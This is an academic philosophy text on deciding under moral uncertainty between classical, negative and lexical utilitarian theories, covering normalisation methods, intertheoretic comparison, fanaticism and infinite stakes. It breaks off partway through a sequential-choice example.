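Variance normalisation can be applied to a narrow or a broad set of options. The narrow version includes only the options available in a particular decision, while the broad version includes the options in all the decisions a person might face. MacAskill and Ord, who helped develop variance normalisation, argued for the broad version with Cotton-Barratt and tentatively for the narrow version with Bykvist, in works published in the same year.

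The broad version allows some decisions to have higher stakes on one theory than on another. The narrow version doesn't. With only two options, it always recommends the one favoured by the theories with more total credence, as Lockhart's rule does. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that this can produce a cycle. Suppose a person has credence 0.4 in a theory that ranks C above B above A, 0.3 in one that ranks A above C above B, and 0.3 in one that ranks B above A above C. She should choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. (This requires at least three theories. With only two, the more likely one wins every pairwise choice.)

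The narrow version also violates contraction consistency, the principle that an option one may choose from a list remains permissible when other options are removed (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). As under range normalisation, a planner with 60% credence in strict negative utilitarianism should switch from the large future to the small one when the dystopia is removed. MacAskill and colleagues are unsure how serious this is. In elections, such violations encourage people to vote tactically by misreporting their rankings, but this problem does not arise with moral theories. They also doubt the standard argument that people with cyclical preferences will pay repeatedly to end up where they started.

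They have two main reasons for preferring the narrow version. The first is that even a tiny credence in a theory on which most options are incomparable with each other threatens to leave almost every choice without a verdict, and they think only the narrow version has a principled way to prevent this. The second is practical. To use the broad version, the planner would have to know roughly where the large future falls among all the options she could ever face, and it is hard to see how she could find out. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept this difficulty because they aim to say which choices are correct, not to provide a usable procedure.

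Their broad version takes its measure from a person's "fundamental prior", the credences she would start with before any evidence. If the measure came from her current credences, the scale would change as she learned about the world, and she might choose an option knowing that choosing it would make her wish she had chosen another. A fundamental prior keeps the scale fixed over a person's life, but the scale can still differ between people. Two planners with the same moral credences and the same evidence could disagree about the large future just because one initially gave dystopias more weight.

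The broad version must also handle theories with no best or worst option. Range normalisation cannot scale them, but an unbounded theory can still have a finite variance if extreme values are rare enough. Suppose the possible amounts of suffering are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each amount has 1/m times the measure of the one before. The mean is finite only if m is greater than 2, and the variance only if m is greater than 4. If m is 3, extreme amounts are not rare enough, so strict negative utilitarianism has a finite mean but an infinite variance, and the rule gives it no scale. Dividing by ever larger standard deviations would reduce every finite difference towards zero, and the theory would lose its influence.

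### Whether the two theories can be compared

MacAskill and colleagues use variance normalisation only for theories that cannot be compared. Where a comparison exists, they think the rule can misrepresent it, as varied-extension cases and amplified theories show. They also object to overriding a genuine comparison because one theory's stakes seem too large. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that risk would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but it would have been absurd to treat the destruction of the planet as less bad for that reason. They think it is likewise a mistake to scale down a moral hypothesis because its stakes are high.

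In another example, Abel has some credence in three theories: that only pleasure has value, that only artistic and scientific accomplishment does, and that both do. He knows how to weigh pleasure against accomplishment if both count, and he uses this exchange rate to compare the two single-value theories. That seems reasonable, but equalising variances leaves out what he believes about the third theory. Classical utilitarianism could similarly provide an exchange rate for comparing strict negative utilitarianism with a theory on which only happiness counts.

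By this standard, strict negative utilitarianism and the classical view look comparable. They differ only in whether happiness counts, so it is natural to compare them by giving a unit of suffering the same weight in both. Tarsney likewise argues that theories that share enough principles can often be compared precisely. Weak negative utilitarianism is more likely to be incomparable with the classical view, for the same reason as prioritarianism, which MacAskill and colleagues use as their example of incomparability.

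This division is awkward because, with a large enough X, weak negative utilitarianism makes almost the same recommendations as the strict theory. Yet if we normalise the weak theory by variance and compare the strict one through a shared suffering unit, the strict theory can have much less influence, even though it is more extreme. Suppose the dystopia is off the list and the planner has 70% credence in negative utilitarianism. If her theory is that suffering counts a million times as much as happiness, the break-even credence is 49%, and she should choose the small future. If her theory is that happiness has no value at all, the break-even credence is 90%, and she should choose the large one.

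One could avoid this by treating both versions as incomparable with the classical view, but then a person who simply stops valuing happiness could not keep her old estimate of how bad suffering is. One could instead treat both as comparable and divide one's credence among amplifications of the weak theory, as MacAskill and colleagues suggest for prioritarianism in their book. Only people who think there is no fact about the amplification would then need variance normalisation.

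A planner could also have credence in all three theories. MacAskill and colleagues would first put the classical and strict theories on their common scale, then set the variance of all the values on that scale equal to the weak theory's variance. Normalising each theory separately would destroy the comparison between the classical and strict theories.

They also briefly consider using the rule within a single theory whose values are incomparable. Someone who believes that happiness and suffering both matter, but that neither can be weighed against the other, could give the two the same variance and add them up. For the four futures, suffering would then count 1.01 times as much as happiness, which is almost exactly classical utilitarianism. Without the dystopia, suffering would count 9.8 times as much.

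## A safe option or an ambitious one: a published comparison of normalisations from 2025

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) apply several scales to one choice about the long-run future. The essay asks how hard it would be for humanity to reach a future nearly as good as the best it could achieve. This looks easy on some moral views and very hard on others, so someone unsure between them needs a way to combine them. One of the example's three views is close to strict negative utilitarianism. The strict view itself isn't included, but one of the scales depends on how it compares with the classical view.

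### Three views and two options

All three views are utilitarian. On the unbounded view, which is classical utilitarianism, twice as much good is always twice as valuable. On the second view, there is a limit to how good or bad a future can be. On the third, there is a limit only to how good it can be, so a worse future is always possible.

The "common-sense utopia" in the example is a society of a hundred billion very happy people at any one time, with hardly any suffering. On the unbounded view, the best feasible future makes excellent use of most of the 20 billion galaxies people might reach, and a utopia around one star is worth almost nothing by comparison. On the two bounded views, the common-sense utopia achieves 80% of the possible value.

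| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only | Chance under the safe option | Chance under the ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 70% |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 90% | 0 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | 0 | 10% |

The values are illustrative, and each view has a credence of one third. (The options in the essay lead to "eutopia" and "dystopia", which the table treats as the best and worst feasible futures.)

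On the unbounded view, the safe option is worth 0.05 and the ambitious one 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. On the view with both limits, the safe option is worth 0.77 and the ambitious one 0.6. On the view with only an upper limit, the safe option is again worth 0.77, but the ambitious one is worth 0.7 − 1,000 = −999.3. The averages across the three views are 0.53 for the safe option and −333 for the ambitious one.

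The huge negative number comes entirely from the view with no lower limit. The other two views together favour the ambitious option. If the unbounded view were the only rival, a credence of about 0.055% in the view with no lower limit would be enough to make the safe option better.

### Other ways to set the scale

These averages depend on the assumption that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on every view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call arbitrary. One could instead equalise the gap between the worst and best futures (a form of range normalisation) or the gap between the worst future and extinction. With the values in the table, both scales favour the ambitious option, because they shrink the third view's −10,000 to about −1.

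Moorhouse and MacAskill find variance normalisation more plausible than any scale based on two outcomes. They apply the broad version, with a fixed prior over outcomes. The safe option then scores only slightly higher than the ambitious one.

They keep their numerical assumptions in a separate spreadsheet, but a simple prior gives the same pattern with the values above. It assigns 1% to the best future and 0.04% to the worst, and divides the rest equally between extinction and the common-sense utopia. The next table also shows the results for other weights on the worst future.

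| Weight of the worst future | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.79 | 1.35 |
| 0.04% | 0.802 | 0.800 |
| 0.01% | 0.81 | −0.83 |

Extinction scores 0 throughout. If the worst future is made a quarter as likely in the prior, the ambitious option scores worse than extinction instead of tying with it, even though the option's actual chance of leading to the worst future is still 10%. As in the earlier case of rare extreme suffering, the third view gains influence as the worst future becomes rarer in the prior.

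The near-tie also depends on the equal credences. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that value has any meaningful lower limit. They point out that in a world already close to the limit, a view that adds up good and bad things separately could approve of a vast amount of extra suffering for the sake of a little happiness. Someone who agreed, and moved their one-third credence in the second view to the third, would clearly favour the safe option under the 0.04% prior. Moving the third view's credence to the second would favour the ambitious option just as clearly. MacAskill has since proposed a theory of the second kind in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which limits the value that any one type of experience can add and by default treats good and bad experiences symmetrically. He admits that its implications for some very bad worlds are hard to accept, but thinks any view that avoids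 fanaticism will have similar ones.

### Comparing the views in pairs

The other method that Moorhouse and MacAskill take seriously compares two views at a time, looking for something on which they agree.

Moorhouse and MacAskill begin with the unbounded view and the one that has only an upper limit. Both count bad things linearly and agree about every trade-off that involves only bad things, so the two views also seem to agree about how bad those things are. To support this, they imagine lowering the upper limit until good futures are worth so little that the view approximates strict negative utilitarianism. They find it plausible that utilitarianism and strict negative utilitarianism agree about how bad bad things are, which amounts to a shared suffering unit.

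Next they compare the two bounded views. These agree about every choice among futures better than extinction, and any reason for putting the upper limit at a certain point should apply equally to both. The gap between extinction and the best future is therefore the same on both views.

Together, the two comparisons put all three views on one scale. The worst future is −1 on the unbounded view and −10,000 on the view with only an upper limit, so matching them means multiplying the unbounded view's values by 10,000.

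| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above only | Bounded above and below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −10,000 | −10,000 | −1 |

The unbounded view now has the highest stakes, because its possible loss is as large as that of the view with no lower limit and its possible gain is 10,000 times that of either bounded view. The ambitious option scores about 1,667 and the safe one about 167, which fits Moorhouse and MacAskill's report that the ambitious option looks far better on this method.

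The change of scale also affects the value of a guaranteed common-sense utopia. On the first scale, it is as good as a gamble with a 53% chance of the best future and extinction otherwise. On the pairwise scale, it is as good as the same gamble with about a one in 3,800 chance of the best future.

The argument about lowering the upper limit needs a correction. Moorhouse and MacAskill specify that their view with only an upper limit aggregates good and bad things *jointly*, so it subtracts suffering from happiness first and then applies the limit to the result. As the limit falls to zero, a future with more happiness than suffering becomes worth nothing, but happiness can still cancel suffering. The large future from the earlier examples, with 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, approaches a value of 0 on this view, while strict negative utilitarianism values it at −100. The view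 would approach strict negative utilitarianism if it aggregated *separately*, applying the limit to happiness alone and then subtracting the suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate aggregation more natural. The mistake matters little for the pairwise method, because both versions agree with the unbounded view about futures that contain only suffering.

A harder question is why agreement about trade-offs should imply agreement about size. The unbounded view and the view with both limits also agree that a coin toss between the best and worst futures is exactly as good as extinction. If this showed that the two views have equal stakes, the unbounded view would lose its factor of 10,000. Sepielli's proposal failed because of this kind of conflict. One can answer that the views agree about the coin toss only because both happen to be symmetrical, whereas they agree about suffering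 because they share a reason for thinking it bad. That is a good answer, but it makes the method depend on the reasons behind the views as well as on their rankings.

The pairwise scale also allows swamping. When credence is split between the unbounded view and the one with both limits, the ambitious option wins if the credence in the unbounded view is above roughly one in 32,000. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no strong conclusion about which scale is right, but they suggest that the unbounded view should have the most influence, at least among options that are all better than extinction. Their reason is that this view has the largest gap between extinction and the best future on both of the methods they find most plausible.

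### Adding strict negative utilitarianism

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't score strict negative utilitarianism itself, so what follows extends their example. On this theory, extinction is at least as good as any future, provided that it is painless and that people would not have prevented suffering elsewhere. (A note in *No Easy Eutopia* makes a similar proviso for views with only an upper limit. They might not favour extinction if aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe and be more likely to make it terrible.)

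The first scale, which sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, cannot include such a theory. If the best future contains no suffering, it is as good as extinction, and no multiplier can turn a gap of zero into a gap of 1. If it contains some suffering, it is worse than extinction, so the gap is negative. Suppose the best future contains 1 unit of suffering and the worst contains 10,000. Multiplying the theory's values by −1 would give the best future a value of 1, but it would give the worst future a value of +10,000.

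Equalising only the size of the gap would preserve the theory's ranking, but it would give strict negative utilitarianism more influence as the best future came closer to the theory's ideal. If the best future contained 0.01 units of suffering instead of 1, the value of the worst future would go from −10,000 to −1,000,000.

A scale based on the worst future and extinction works, since strict negative utilitarianism sees a large gap between them. If the worst future contains no happiness, this scale gives classical and strict negative utilitarians a shared suffering unit. (It fails for the opposite theory, on which only happiness counts, because that theory sees no difference between extinction and a world of pure suffering.)

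The next table adds strict negative utilitarianism as a fourth view and gives each of the four a credence of one quarter. It assumes that neither the best future nor the common-sense utopia contains any suffering, and uses the 0.04% prior for variance normalisation.

| What the scale equalises | Three views: safe | Three views: ambitious | Four views: safe | Four views: ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
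| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 | undefined | undefined |
| Worst to best | 0.137 | 0.167 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.273 | 0.367 | 0.205 | 0.250 |
| Variance | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.602 | −0.650 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 167 | 1,667 | 126 | 1,000 |

Scores are comparable only within the same row and the same set of views. Adding the fourth view narrowly reverses the result when the views are scaled to have equal worst-to-best gaps, and it breaks the near-tie under variance normalisation. It doesn't change the choice on the pairwise scale, because the ambitious option scores 5,499 higher on the unbounded view and only 1,000 lower on strict negative utilitarianism. If those were the only two theories, the options would tie at an 85% credence in strict negative utilitarianism.

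In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) also estimates, based on draft work, that suffering should count around 4 to 10 times as much as happiness once one allows for moral uncertainty. Reaching those ratios would require a credence of 75% to 90% in strict negative utilitarianism if the theories share a suffering unit, but only 3% to 9% in a weak theory with X = 100 if they share a happiness unit. His estimate is one reason he suspects that work on achieving very good futures is generally a higher priority than work on preventing astronomical suffering, though he is far from certain.

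### The size of the reachable universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill have a general objection to scales based on the best or worst feasible future. How good or bad those futures are depends on how much of the universe people can affect, and around the 1920s astronomers began to realise that this was over a billion times more than they had thought. Someone using such a scale at the time to choose between projects whose effects she already knew would have had to respond by giving the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this absurd, since learning that the universe is bigger is no reason to ignore the view on which its size matters most.

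The objection is convincing when one view is bounded and the other is not. Suppose the reachable universe becomes a billion times larger. On the unbounded view, the best future becomes a billion times better. If its value must stay at 1, the value of the common-sense utopia falls from 0.0001 to 0.0000000000001 on that view, while it stays at 0.8 on the bounded views.

But the objection doesn't apply to the comparison between classical and strict negative utilitarianism, because neither limits how bad things can get. If the worst future contains a billion times as much suffering as before, it becomes a billion times worse on both theories, and a scale based on the worst future and extinction still gives them the same unit of suffering. Even the worst-to-best scale is unaffected if the best future improves by the same factor, because its exchange rate, 1 + H/D, depends only on the ratio of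 the most happiness possible to the most suffering possible.

Choosing an outcome of fixed size also avoids the problem for bounded views. If every view gives the common-sense utopia a value of 0.8, the unbounded view's values must be multiplied by 8,000, close to the pairwise method's 10,000. The ambitious option then wins by about 1,267 to 134. News about distant galaxies changes how much is at stake in reaching them, but not the value of a project on Earth. Strict negative utilitarians would need a different outcome, such as a dystopia confined to the solar system, because they see little or no difference between the common-sense utopia and extinction.

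Variance normalisation avoids the objection only if the prior stays fixed when people learn how large the universe is. A fixed prior should presumably cover universes of many sizes, and Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the resulting problem in a note. People who held an unbounded view and did not yet know what the world was like would want that view to have the most influence in worlds with far more value to create than ours, so it might have very little influence here. Suppose the prior gives a chance of one in a thousand to a reachable universe a million times larger than ours. The unbounded view's standard deviation becomes about 32,000 times as large, so its influence on decisions in our universe falls by the same factor. Strict negative utilitarianism loses just as much, since the worst future also becomes a million times worse. The view with both limits keeps its influence, so the comparison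 favours the safe option.

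## A small credence that extreme suffering can never be outweighed

Lexical negative utilitarians think that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. Suppose a planner gives their view a credence of one in a million and puts the rest in classical utilitarianism. She can bring about either no future at all or a future with a trillion units of happiness in which one person is tortured. The torture amounts to 1,000 units of suffering, and nobody else suffers.

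On classical utilitarianism, the future is worth just under a trillion units. On strict negative utilitarianism with a shared suffering unit, it is worth −1,000, so a one-in-a-million credence in that theory would subtract only 0.001. On the lexical theory, the obvious value is −∞. The expected choiceworthiness of the future is then

0.999999 × 999,999,999,000 + 0.000001 × (−∞) = −∞

and no future, which scores 0, is better. The result would be the same with a credence of one in a trillion, or with a trillion times as much happiness.

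In a similar case from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism and has 1% credence in a view on which lying is infinitely wrong, so MEC forbids the lie, which seems absurd. Jacob Ross suggested that the mistake might be to have any ordinary credence in such a view. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a credence of zero means being certain that no evidence could change one's mind, and we can easily imagine evidence for absolutism, such as all our intellectual peers coming to accept it after long reflection. The planner has the same reason not to give lexical negative utilitarianism zero credence, since some thoughtful people already accept it.

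### Why no finite number will do

Replacing −∞ with a very large finite number would misrepresent the theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that real numbers can represent a ranking of gambles by expected value only if the ranking satisfies certain axioms. One of these, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Here A is the happy future without the torture, B is no future, and C is the happy future with the torture. A lexical theory that puts minimising the expected amount of torture first ranks every gamble with any chance of C below B, which violates continuity. If C were worth −10¹⁸, the theory would permit almost a one-in-a-million chance of torture to gain the trillion units of happiness. A larger finite penalty would reduce that chance, but not to zero.

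Under this theory, a pair of numbers can represent an outcome's value. The first is minus the number of tortures, and the second is the value of everything else, so the future is (−1, 10¹²) and no future is (0, 0). The second numbers matter only if the first are equal. Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* includes such pairs among the many structures a moral theory might have. Pairs also distinguish a future with one torture from a future with a billion, whereas both would be worth −∞ if each torture were worth −∞.

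Some theories have nearly the same effect with finite numbers. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes views on which badness rises so steeply with intensity that no physically possible amount of milder suffering could be worse than one instance of the most extreme kind. If a similar view gives the torture a value of −10³⁰, a one-in-a-million credence in that view subtracts 10²⁴ from a future worth 10¹². Infinite stakes make fanaticism worse, but the planner's problem doesn't depend on them.

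### Opposed infinities

Now suppose the future also contains a moment of supreme bliss, and the planner has a one-in-a-billion credence in a theory on which no amount of suffering can outweigh such bliss. The future is worth +∞ on that theory and −∞ on the lexical negative one. Their credence-weighted sum is undefined, however small either credence is, so the future cannot be compared with anything under MEC.

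MacAskill and colleagues say this problem "simply breaks MEC". They think it would arise in every real decision, because any option is infinitely right on some theory and infinitely wrong on another, and neither theory deserves a credence of exactly zero.

One repair is to choose the option whose chance of infinite value minus its chance of infinite disvalue is greatest. The planner would then reject the future, since its one-in-a-million chance of infinite disvalue exceeds its one-in-a-billion chance of infinite value. Baker objects that this rule ignores everything finite. It would rank a near-certainty of an enormous amount of extreme suffering, with a minute chance of infinite value, above a guaranteed astronomical but finite good.

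Another repair uses the surreal numbers, which include an infinite number ω that obeys more of the usual rules of arithmetic. Half of ω is less than ω, for example, and ω − ω is 0. If the torture is worth −ω and the bliss +ω, the future's expected value is −0.000000999ω plus about a trillion. This value is defined, but it is below every finite number, so the lexical negative theory still determines the choice.

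Using surreal numbers also brings back the problem of a common scale. If the bliss is worth 2,000ω instead of ω, the infinite part becomes positive and the planner should choose the future. The two lexical theories do not provide an exchange rate between torture and bliss, just as classical and negative utilitarianism do not provide one between their units.

### Giving classical utilitarianism infinite stakes

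Comparing the lexical theory with classical utilitarianism requires a similar choice of scale. The calculation that gave −∞ used a scale on which happiness has the same value in both theories, which makes torture infinitely worse in the lexical theory. We could instead use a scale on which torture is equally bad in both, which makes the value of happiness infinitesimal in the lexical theory. MacAskill and colleagues similarly suggest that Doug's two theories could be compared by treating a lie as equally bad in both, instead of treating a life as equally valuable.

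The future's value on the lexical theory is (−1, 10¹²) in both rows of the next table, and only its classical value changes. If 1,000 classical units of suffering are as bad as one torture on the lexical theory, the future's happiness is worth a billion tortures.

| What the theories agree about | Classical value of the future | Credence in the lexical theory needed to reject the future |
|---|---|---|
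| Value of happiness | (0, 999,999,999,000) | anything above 0 |
| Badness of the torture | (999,999,999, 0) | 99.9999999% |

These are the shared happiness unit and the shared suffering unit again, at their most extreme.

MacAskill and colleagues find it more natural for Doug's theories to agree about the value of a life, but they aren't certain, so they suggest that he split his utilitarian credence between the two versions. He may then lie if his credence in the amplified version is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. The planner needs an even smaller share. If his credence in the lexical theory is one in a million, a credence of about one in 10¹⁵ in the amplified classical theory is enough for the future to count as better.

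But if we can amplify classical utilitarianism in this way, we can do the same to the lexical theory. On some amplified version of it, the torture would be infinitely worse than anything is on the amplified classical theory, and any credence in that version would reverse the verdict. A further amplification of classical utilitarianism would reverse it again. If the planner has some credence in every theory in this sequence, she gets no answer, because the next theory always reverses the verdict. Stopping after the first classical amplification gives the intuitive result, but it is hard to see any other reason to stop there.

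### The world-destruction objection

MEC's recommendation to choose no future resembles the conclusion that the best-known objection to negative utilitarianism draws from the theory. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so a negative utilitarian would think the ruler had a duty to use the weapon. Smart thought this plainly wicked. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) traces the objection to Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in Swedish in 1955. He directed it at his own theory, on which goods cannot counterbalance some evils, so its target was something like a lexical theory from the start.

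Under MEC with infinite stakes, the objection makes no practical difference, however strong it is, unless it reduces one's credence in the theory to zero. Someone might find Smart's argument so convincing that her credence in lexical negative utilitarianism drops from 10% to one in a million. Under MEC, she should still do what the theory recommends, including the act that persuaded her to reject it.

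The planner only declines to create people, whereas Smart's ruler kills them. Knutsson stresses that much of the objection's force comes from this violence, which is separate from how a theory weighs happiness against suffering. The killing can also leave MEC unable to rank the ruler's options. If the ruler has some credence in a view on which killing is infinitely wrong, using the weapon is worth −∞, and if the future contains torture, not using it is worth −∞ too.

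Knutsson also argues that traditional utilitarians face equally serious objections of the same kind. According to traditional utilitarianism, it would be right to painlessly kill everyone in a paradise if they were replaced with slightly happier beings. MEC would give the same result for a person almost certain of that theory, with only finite values involved, unless their credence in a rival theory changed it. If Knutsson is right, Smart's argument is not a good reason for the planner to give lexical negative utilitarianism a much lower credence than traditional utilitarianism.

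Knutsson also replies that killing everyone may not minimise suffering in practice. Without humans, more wild animals might suffer, sentient life could evolve again, and nobody from Earth could reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe. Negative utilitarians also have tactical reasons to cooperate with people who have other goals. Knutsson mentions opposing considerations and does not claim to settle the question. These replies may change what the lexical theory recommends, but under MEC that theory would still determine the choice, based on a guess about which option leads to the least torture.

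### Whether the problem is specific to moral uncertainty

MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that fanaticism also arises from doubt about facts. Someone who maximises expected value can't dismiss the possibility of an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. MacAskill and colleagues expect the best solution for factual doubt to work for moral doubt too, so they think fanaticism is not a special problem for MEC.

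Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* how hard a solution is to find. Their main example is about happy years of life, but the argument also works with suffering. The suffering version starts with one certain year of suffering, then repeatedly multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each step seems to make things worse, because ten times as much suffering is at stake and the probability is barely lower. After 50,000 steps, there is a less than one in 10²¹ chance of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of suffering. If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, this remote chance is worse than a certain year of suffering.

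Anyone who rejects this conclusion must deny transitivity or think that, at some step, a slightly lower risk makes up for any increase in suffering, however large. Beckstead and Thomas call the second option "timidity" and consider it especially implausible for suffering, since extra years of bad life don't seem to become less bad. They also argue that under an expected-utility approach to moral uncertainty, a person with any credence in a reckless theory, under which such remote chances can determine the right choice, must be reckless herself.

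This supports the claim that the problem isn't unique to MEC. Even a planner certain of classical utilitarianism could have to give up the happy future to avoid a tiny chance of a vast finite disaster. But the reply doesn't settle what she should do about the torture. It helps only if the problem of tiny chances has a solution that also works for moral theories, which Baker doubts after examining several candidates.

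### Bounds and attitudes to risk

The simplest candidate is a limit on how good or bad anything can be. If no theory may give an option a value below −10¹⁵, a one-in-a-million credence in the lexical theory subtracts at most a billion units, which the trillion-unit future easily outweighs. But with that limit, the lexical theory would permit a chance of torture of about one in a thousand in return for the happiness, so it would no longer be lexical. The planner would also still have her one-in-a-million credence in the original, unbounded theory. Baker raises this objection to bounds in general.

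Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility instead adjusts the probabilities to fit a person's attitude to risk. A cautious person might square the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, so a fair coin flip that pays 10 or nothing is worth 2.5 to her instead of 5. Squaring the probability makes the planner's problem worse. The chance that the lexical theory is false is 0.999999, and its square is about 0.999998, so the worst case gets a weight of about two in a million instead of one.

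Baker notes that caution helps against fanaticism about very good outcomes, but fanaticism about very bad ones calls for risk seeking. A risk-seeking planner whose risk function is the square root would roughly halve the weight of the worst case, but half of a one-in-a-million share of −∞ is still −∞. To avoid this, the risk function would have to reduce small probabilities to exactly zero. Baker cites several objections to doing so, including that it can violate dominance. Suppose two futures differ only in that the second has an extra torture and just enough extra happiness to make up for it on classical utilitarianism. A planner who ignored the lexical theory would be indifferent between them, although the first is equally good on classical utilitarianism and better on the lexical theory.

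Another proposal, which Baker takes more seriously, is to convert choiceworthiness into a bounded utility. His example is U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100), which approaches 100 for very good options and −100 for very bad ones. The happy future has a utility of almost exactly 100 on classical utilitarianism and −100 on the lexical theory. Its expected utility is therefore about 99.9998, and the planner should choose it.

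Near the bounds, however, the size of the stakes barely matters. The break-even credence for this future is 50%, and it would still be 50% with a quadrillion units of happiness or a billion tortures. The function also favors risk when outcomes are bad. A sure loss of 100 has a utility of −76, while a coin toss between 0 and a loss of 1,000 has an expected utility of −50. The planner should therefore prefer an even chance of 1,000 units of suffering to a certainty of 100, which is an odd policy, especially for someone worried about extreme suffering.

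Baker's other objection is that the planner should also be unsure whether this attitude to risk is right. If she has some credence in ordinary MEC, the future is worth −∞ on that rule and about 100 on the bounded one, so the original problem returns when she weighs the two rules against each other. She could avoid this by holding that people who are unsure about decision theory should follow the correct one, whatever they believe. Baker leaves this possibility open.

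### Knowing that a theory is false

Some philosophers think we may ignore possibilities that we know to be false, even if our credence in them isn't quite zero. When a stranger promises astronomical rewards in exchange for a wallet, we surely know that the promise is a lie. To ignore lexical negative utilitarianism on the same grounds, the planner would need to know that it is false. Baker thinks it would be overconfident to claim such knowledge about absolutist moral theories in general, given that Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe defended them. The published replies to Smart also make it hard to claim this knowledge from the world-destruction objection.

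Ruling out the lexical theory would not be enough. With a shared happiness unit, a one-in-a-million credence in weak negative utilitarianism makes the planner reject the future once X exceeds about 10¹⁵. Variance normalisation would cap this effect. The planner might claim to know that any theory with such high stakes is false. Baker answers that if she ruled out every theory above some level of stakes, she could easily have made the same judgment about a theory just below that level and been wrong, so her judgment is too unreliable to count as knowledge.

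### Normalising a lexical theory

Baker objects that normalisation ignores stakes. His example is a person torn between Peter Singer's view on giving to the poor and Dudeism, a religion that advises people to take it easy and is modelled on a character in *The Big Lebowski*. Giving the two equal influence seems wrong because much more is at stake if Singer is right.

It is unclear what one would normalise in a lexical theory. If torture is worth −∞, the theory has an infinite range and no usable variance. Tarsney doubts that any general principle could extend variance normalisation to theories with several dimensions or infinite values. One could still scale only the top level, the number of tortures, and treat it as an ordinary theory.

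If the happy future and no future are the only options, the planner should follow the more probable theory and choose the happy future. But if the scale covers all conceivable options, and few of them involve torture, a single torture takes up a very large share of the less probable theory's influence. In the earlier case where such options had a measure of one in a trillion, a credence of about one in a million, the same as the planner's, was enough to outweigh a gain of one standard deviation on classical utilitarianism.

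Scaling only the top level also discards what the theory implies about everything except torture. Nothing is lost if its second level agrees with classical utilitarianism, but many people who give priority to preventing torture also give extra weight to ordinary suffering. If the planner keeps the second level as a tie-breaker, it matters only when the combined scores are equal. If she scales both levels and adds them, enough happiness can outweigh a torture, which lexical negative utilitarians deny.

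We could also treat the theory as only a ranking of the options. MacAskill and colleagues would then score each option by how many others it beats, minus how many beat it. With only two options, the planner again chooses the future. Tarsney tentatively favours combining theories of the same structure first, then choosing the option most likely to be permissible. This gives the same result here. Both methods avoid infinite numbers, but they give the same answer whether the future contains one torture or a billion.

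### Asking what one would want if the theory were true

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) blames the problem on taking numbers directly from moral theories. He proposes that the planner ask how much she would want each option if a given theory were true, then multiply the strength of that desire by her credence in the theory. Her desires reflect self-interest and other concerns as well as morality, and they are already on one scale because they are all hers.

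Suppose she would want the happy future with a strength of 100 if classical utilitarianism were true, and would want to prevent it with a strength of 10,000 if the lexical theory were true. The lexical theory then contributes only −0.01, and she should choose the future. This would reverse only if her desire to prevent the future were about a million times as strong as her desire to bring it about.

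Makins accepts that an unlikely theory will still determine the choices of people with such extreme desires, and thinks this is reasonable because those choices reflect what they care about. He claims only that his rule is instrumentally rational, meaning that it serves a person's ends. The planner could follow it perfectly and still deserve moral criticism. The problem would return under strong motivational internalism, the view that moral judgments always provide overriding motivation, but Makins thinks people who hold that view have little reason to object when a high-stakes theory determines the choice.

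The proposal is least helpful to a planner who wants only to do what is right. If she supposes that no happiness could make up for the torture, she should presumably want to avoid the torture however much happiness is lost, and no desire of finite strength would be strong enough for that. She can assign a finite strength anyway, but then she is supposing that the theory is true while wanting something that is wrong according to it.

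She could also accept MEC's verdict. Baker warns that finding the most plausible infinite-stakes theory would then become a top priority, and that the search would lead out of philosophy and into comparative religion and mysticism. He thinks such consequences count heavily in favour of methods that don't maximise an expected value, such as bargaining between theories.

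## Repeated choices and a divided budget: deciding without a common unit

People who find no common unit for their moral theories can normalise each decision separately, as the narrow form of variance normalisation does, or follow the theory they find most likely. Under range normalisation, the planner with two planets ended up with a plan that was worse than an alternative on both of her theories. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that all these methods can lead to such results.

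For example, Leila divides her credence equally among classical utilitarianism, strict negative utilitarianism and a theory about promises and rights. Three projects come up one after another, and she can accept or reject each.

| Project | Classical | Strict negative | Rights-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 11 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and keeps a small promise | 1 | −10 | 1 |
| Removes 1 unit of suffering by seriously violating someone's rights | 1 | 1 | −10 |
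| Removes 1 unit of suffering and 11 of happiness, and keeps a small promise | −10 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | −8 | −8 | −8 |

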